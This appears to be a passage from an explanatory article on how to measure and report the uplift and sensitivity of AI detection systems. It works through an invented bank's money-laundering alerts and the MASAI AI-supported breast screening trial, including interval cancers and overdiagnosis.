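The ratio of the completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7, so a very large absolute gain is unlikely. The difference is more informative than the ratio for readers who want to know how many more novices could succeed with AI.

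One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, explains that such a trial measures the model's capability together with the participants' ability to use it. It may therefore underestimate what more practised users could do. The researcher also considers the control group's result useful in itself, because experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more.

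In both trials, the researchers knew how many people attempted each task and which of them succeeded. The Active Site completion rates have denominators of 77 and 76 because the researchers recruited those participants. An evaluator of a discovery system doesn't have the corresponding figure, the number of true cases there are to find.

### When the outcome is a number of finds

Suppose the invented bank randomly assigns 50,000 of its accounts to the AI system and the other 50,000 to the old rules. Each half will contain about 500 true cases, though the bank doesn't know that number. On average, the AI system will find 250 and the rules 115, which gives an uplift of 2.17. This is the same ratio as when both systems searched all the accounts, but its 95% interval is wider, at about 1.7 to 2.7 instead of 1.9 to 2.4.

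Running both systems on the same accounts is therefore better where it's possible. Randomisation is more useful when people work with the AI system, because a radiologist who has seen its marks on an X-ray can't then read it as if the marks weren't there.

Randomisation makes the two halves similar, apart from chance, in every respect, including the number of true cases and how hard they are to find. It doesn't reveal that number. If the bank's investigators had confirmed the same 500 and 230 finds, the following totals would all be possible:

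| True cases at the bank | AI system's sensitivity | Old rules' sensitivity | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 83% | 38% | 2.17 | 45 points |
| 1,000 (actual) | 50% | 23% | 2.17 | 27 points |
| 6,000 | 8% | 4% | 2.17 | 4.5 points |

The ratio stays the same, but the difference in sensitivity falls from 45 points to 4.5. A bank that reports uplift as a percentage-point gain in sensitivity must therefore have estimated or assumed the total. Without the total, it can report a difference only by dividing by something it can count, such as the number of accounts ("2.7 more finds per 1,000 accounts").

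An operator can also raise the uplift without improving the model. Suppose the bank lowers the AI system's threshold so that it flags 5,000 accounts instead of 1,250, and finds 700 true cases instead of 500. The uplift rises to 3.0, but precision falls from 40% to 14%. The bank gets about 18 extra false alarms for each of the 200 extra true cases.

This may be a good trade-off if missing a launderer does enough harm, but the headline figure doesn't show that there was one. The result is very different if the bank holds the investigators' workload constant. Suppose they check 1,250 randomly chosen alerts from each system. They would find 125 true cases among the old rules' alerts, and either 500 or 175 among the AI system's, depending on its threshold.

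| AI system's threshold | Alerts | Finds | Precision | Uplift when investigators check every alert | Uplift when they check 1,250 per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,250 | 500 | 40% | 2.17 | 4.0 |
| Lower | 5,000 | 700 | 14% | 3.04 | 1.4 |

When the workload is fixed, the comparison depends only on precision, so lowering the threshold cuts the uplift from 4.0 to 1.4. Both columns are correct, so any claim of uplift in finds should include the number of alerts that produced those finds.

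Neither of the colonoscopy trials in Sánchez's review measured whether fewer patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. In the trial with the higher detection rates, the gain came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. The patients' later health would have shown more about whether the extra finds mattered.

### More cancers from the same number of women

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured uplift in finds and then added follow-up. It randomly assigned 105,934 women who attended breast screening in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022 to a control group or an AI group. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.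 The radiologists could see the scores, and for higher-risk examinations they could switch on marks highlighting suspicious areas.

MASAI therefore compares AI and, for most women, one radiologist with two radiologists working without AI. It doesn't measure what the program would find by itself. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the results at screening:

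| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Precision of recalls | 30.5% | 25.5% |

The cancer detection rate in the AI group was 1.29 times the rate in the control group (95% interval 1.09 to 1.51), or about 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women. The AI group had only seven more false alarms, so a lower threshold for recalling women is unlikely to explain the extra detections. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

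The researchers analysed women by the group they were assigned to. Because of a software failure, the program never scored the X-rays of 342 women in the AI group, but their results still count towards that group. Removing them would probably have made little difference here, but in general the cases a system fails to process may not be typical.

Uplift can also change as people get used to working with AI. The ratio was 1.2 in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women and later rose to 1.29. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the program better and come to trust it more, although the increase could easily be due to chance.

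The reference standard for these finds was strong, because pathologists examined tissue from biopsies or surgery. But doctors had no reason to take tissue from women they hadn't recalled. At this stage, the researchers had the top row of the two-by-two table for each group and knew almost nothing about the cancers that screening had missed.

### Waiting for missed cases to appear

Taking tissue from thousands of women with normal X-rays would be unethical and expensive, so the researchers waited. Some of the missed cancers would grow large enough to cause symptoms, and doctors would then diagnose them in the usual way.

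An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Tracking these cancers provides a delayed reference standard that can reveal missed cases in both trial groups without anyone having to decide whom to test.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. These rates correspond to 82 and 93 cancers. Adding them to the cancers found at screening gives each group's sensitivity:

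| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI procedure could therefore have done anything from reducing interval cancers by about a third to increasing them by nearly a fifth. The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI procedure was not much worse than standard reading, which they defined in advance as an increase of no more than 20%. The result just meets that condition, but it doesn't show that the AI procedure reduces interval cancers.

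Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. As at the invented bank, this figure hardly depends on how many cases were missed.

Follow-up can bias estimates of sensitivity in either direction. Some interval cancers may have started growing after the screening, or may have been too small for anyone to see at the time, so counting them as misses makes the estimate too low. Other cancers were visible at screening but grew too slowly to cause symptoms within two years, and leaving them out makes the estimate too high. Longer follow-up would reveal more of these slow-growing cancers, but it would also include more that started after the screening.

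The method works better when more of the missed cases eventually come to light. Missed breast cancers often do, but money laundering has no symptoms, and launderers try to stay hidden. Suppose that a quarter of the 439 cases that both systems missed at the invented bank are discovered within two years, through police inquiries or tip-offs. The bank would then know of 561 + 110 = 671 true cases and calculate the AI system's sensitivity as 500 / 671, or 75%, when it is really 50%. If the discovered cases are mostly easy ones, the bank would also misjudge what its systems miss.

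The results also take a long time to arrive. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. AI developers may release several new versions of a system in that time. The researcher who wrote for METR counted four frontier models released during the Active Site trial.

### Why the two totals should match

The sensitivities of 80.5% and 73.8% have different denominators. The AI group had 420 known cancers, or 7.9 per 1,000 women, and the control group had 355, or 6.7 per 1,000. Women were assigned to the groups at random, and the way an X-ray is read doesn't cause cancer, so the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find.

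Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had only about 17 interval cancers instead of 82. In total, the AI group had 65 more known cancers than the control group.

Earlier detection could explain the gap. The control group may have had about 65 similar cancers that its radiologists missed and that had not yet caused symptoms. These would appear at the next screening or later.

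Overdiagnosis could also explain it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as detecting cancers that would never cause symptoms or death if left untreated. The pathologist is right that an overdiagnosed cancer is cancer, so it counts as a find and improves precision, but the woman may have surgery she didn't need. Vulnerability researchers have a milder version of this problem with real bugs that have little effect on security.

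Or the AI group may have included more women with cancer. If both groups had the same underlying rate, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. So chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain part of it.

The gain in sensitivity depends on which explanation is right. If earlier detection explains the whole gap, the control group also had 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women, and screening found only 62.6% of them. If overdiagnosis explains the whole gap, the extra cancers should not count, and screening in the AI group found about 274 of the 356 cancers that mattered, or 77.0%.

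| Explanation for the whole gap | Cancers per 1,000 women | AI group's sensitivity | Control group's sensitivity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdiagnosis | 6.7 in both groups | 77.0% | 73.8% | 3 points |
| Chance | 7.9 and 6.7 | 80.5% | 73.8% | 7 points |
| Earlier detection | 7.9 in both groups | 80.5% | 62.6% | 18 points |

The published gain of 6.7 points is therefore correct only if the two groups really had different numbers of cancers, which randomisation makes unlikely. If both groups had the same total, the gain could be from about 3 to 18 points, before allowing for sampling error. The true sensitivities of both procedures may also be lower than any in the table, because neither total includes slow-growing cancers that both procedures would miss.

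Sensitivity divides by the number of known cancers, which increases when a procedure finds more of them. The detection rates don't have this problem, because they divide by the number of women screened, which the AI system can't affect.

### Evidence for and against overdiagnosis

Gommers and colleagues read the results as consistently favourable to AI, citing higher sensitivity, unchanged specificity and fewer interval cancers with unfavourable features. They conclude that health services may consider adopting the procedure. Hernström and colleagues argue that AI contributes to the early detection of clinically relevant cancers. The types of cancer found in each trial group provide some evidence both for and against this view.

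| Found at screening | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| In situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue | 68 | 45 |
| of which low-grade ductal | 3 | 3 |
| of which high-grade ductal | 32 | 20 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| of which grade I, the least aggressive | 100 | 67 |
| of which triple-negative, an aggressive type | 16 | 6 |
| of which larger than 20 millimetres | 44 | 48 |

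Low-grade in situ cancers are among the cancers most likely to be harmless, and the AI group had no more of them than the control group. But it had 12 more high-grade in situ cancers, which are likely to become invasive, and 10 more triple-negative cancers. Most of the increase in invasive cancers up to 20 millimetres across was in those of 11 to 20 millimetres rather than in smaller ones.

However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which tend to grow slowly. In situ cancers also increased by half, and Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that the nine extra intermediate-grade cases could add to overdiagnosis. The number of large tumours hardly changed, but this is weak evidence either way because the results cover only one screening round. If AI finds cancers earlier, large tumours should become rarer in later rounds.

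The published figures also break down the gap of 65 by type of cancer. The next table adds the interval cancers to those found at screening and separates invasive cancers of the luminal A subtype from other invasive cancers, which have a poorer outlook and are more likely to appear between screenings.

| | AI group: screening + interval | Control group: screening + interval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
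| Invasive, not luminal A | 98 + 43 = 141 | 77 + 59 = 136 | 5 |
| Other invasive, nearly all luminal A at screening | 172 + 32 = 204 | 140 + 30 = 170 | 34 |
| In situ | 68 + 7 = 75 | 45 + 4 = 49 | 26 |
| All | 338 + 82 = 420 | 262 + 93 = 355 | 65 |

The two groups had nearly the same total number of the more dangerous invasive cancers. The AI group had 21 more at screening and 16 fewer afterwards, as expected if the AI procedure finds cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years. The similar totals also make the sensitivities easier to compare. Sensitivity was 70% in the AI group and 57% in the control group, a gain of 13 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 2 to 24. The interval is wide, and a subgroup that stands out after the results are known may owe part of its advantage to chance. Still, this is better evidence of a real benefit than the overall sensitivities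 are.

Nearly all of the gap comes from luminal A and in situ cancers. Earlier detection and overdiagnosis would both produce this pattern. A slow-growing cancer that the control group's radiologists missed would probably not cause symptoms within two years, whether it would become dangerous after five years or never.

For the same reason, one common argument against overdiagnosis is weaker than it looks. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes it as a sign of real benefit that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But an invasive cancer that would never have caused harm would probably also be small and confined to the breast.

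An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, commenting on early results from AI-supported screening, suggested comparing the mix of cancers in the two groups, because similar grades and subtypes would lessen fears of overdiagnosis. The mix was fairly similar in the MASAI trial. In situ cancers made up 20% of the cancers found in the AI group and 17% in the control group, and grade I cancers made up 37% of invasive cancers in the AI group and 31% in the control group.

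A similar mix suggests that the extra cancers are no more likely to be harmless than those that screening usually finds. However, researchers disagree widely about how many of those are harmless. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a British estimate of 3.7% of the cancers found by screening. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports an estimate of 19% of the cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening, and Wang and colleagues cite a range from about 10% to more than 50%. Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, about 3 would be overdiagnosed at a rate of 3.7%, 14 at 19%, and 38 at 50%.

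Sánchez points out that none of MASAI's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so AI's effect on either is unknown. Longer follow-up could help show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. The control group's total should catch up over the following years if those cancers were found early, but the gap should remain if they were overdiagnosed.

This test works only if the control group stays on standard screening. If all the women have AI-supported screening in the next round, radiologists will probably find many of the same slow-growing cancers in the control group. The totals would then converge even if all of those cancers were harmless.

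### Reporting uplift together with missed cases

Uplift and sensitivity answer different questions, and the evidence for one can't replace the evidence for the other.

| | Uplift in finds | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many more true cases does this procedure find than the alternative? | What share of all true cases does it find? |
| Requires | The same items or randomised groups, with equally strict checks | An estimate of the number of missed cases |
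| Useful for | Choosing between two systems | Deciding how much risk remains |
| At the invented bank | 2.17 | 50% |

The guidelines for AI trials include a one-sentence template for reporting a result. It gives the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparator and the study period, and it says how far the result applies. For a discovery system, the report should add how many items each system flagged, who checked them, and how the evaluator estimated the number of missed cases. For the invented bank, it could read:

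The AI system and the old rules searched the same 100,000 accounts over the same period. Investigators confirmed 500 laundering cases from the AI system's 1,250 alerts and 230 from the old rules' 2,300, so the AI system found 2.17 times as many (95% interval 1.94 to 2.44). They also checked a random sample of 2,000 of the 96,769 accounts that neither system flagged and found 9 more cases. Based on that sample, the AI system's estimated sensitivity, the share of all laundering cases it flagged, is 50% (36% to 66%). These results may not apply to other banks or to later versions of the system.

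If the bank had instead estimated the missed cases by capture-recapture, it would need to state how it assumed the two systems were related and show how the total changes under other assumptions. If it had used follow-up, it would need to say how long it waited and how missed cases could have come to light.

When a trial compares separate groups, the report should give each group's total number of known cases per 1,000 people or items alongside its sensitivity. In the MASAI results, the sensitivities of 80.5% and 73.8% are shares of different totals, 7.9 and 6.7 cancers per 1,000 people, and a reader could not tell this from the percentages alone.
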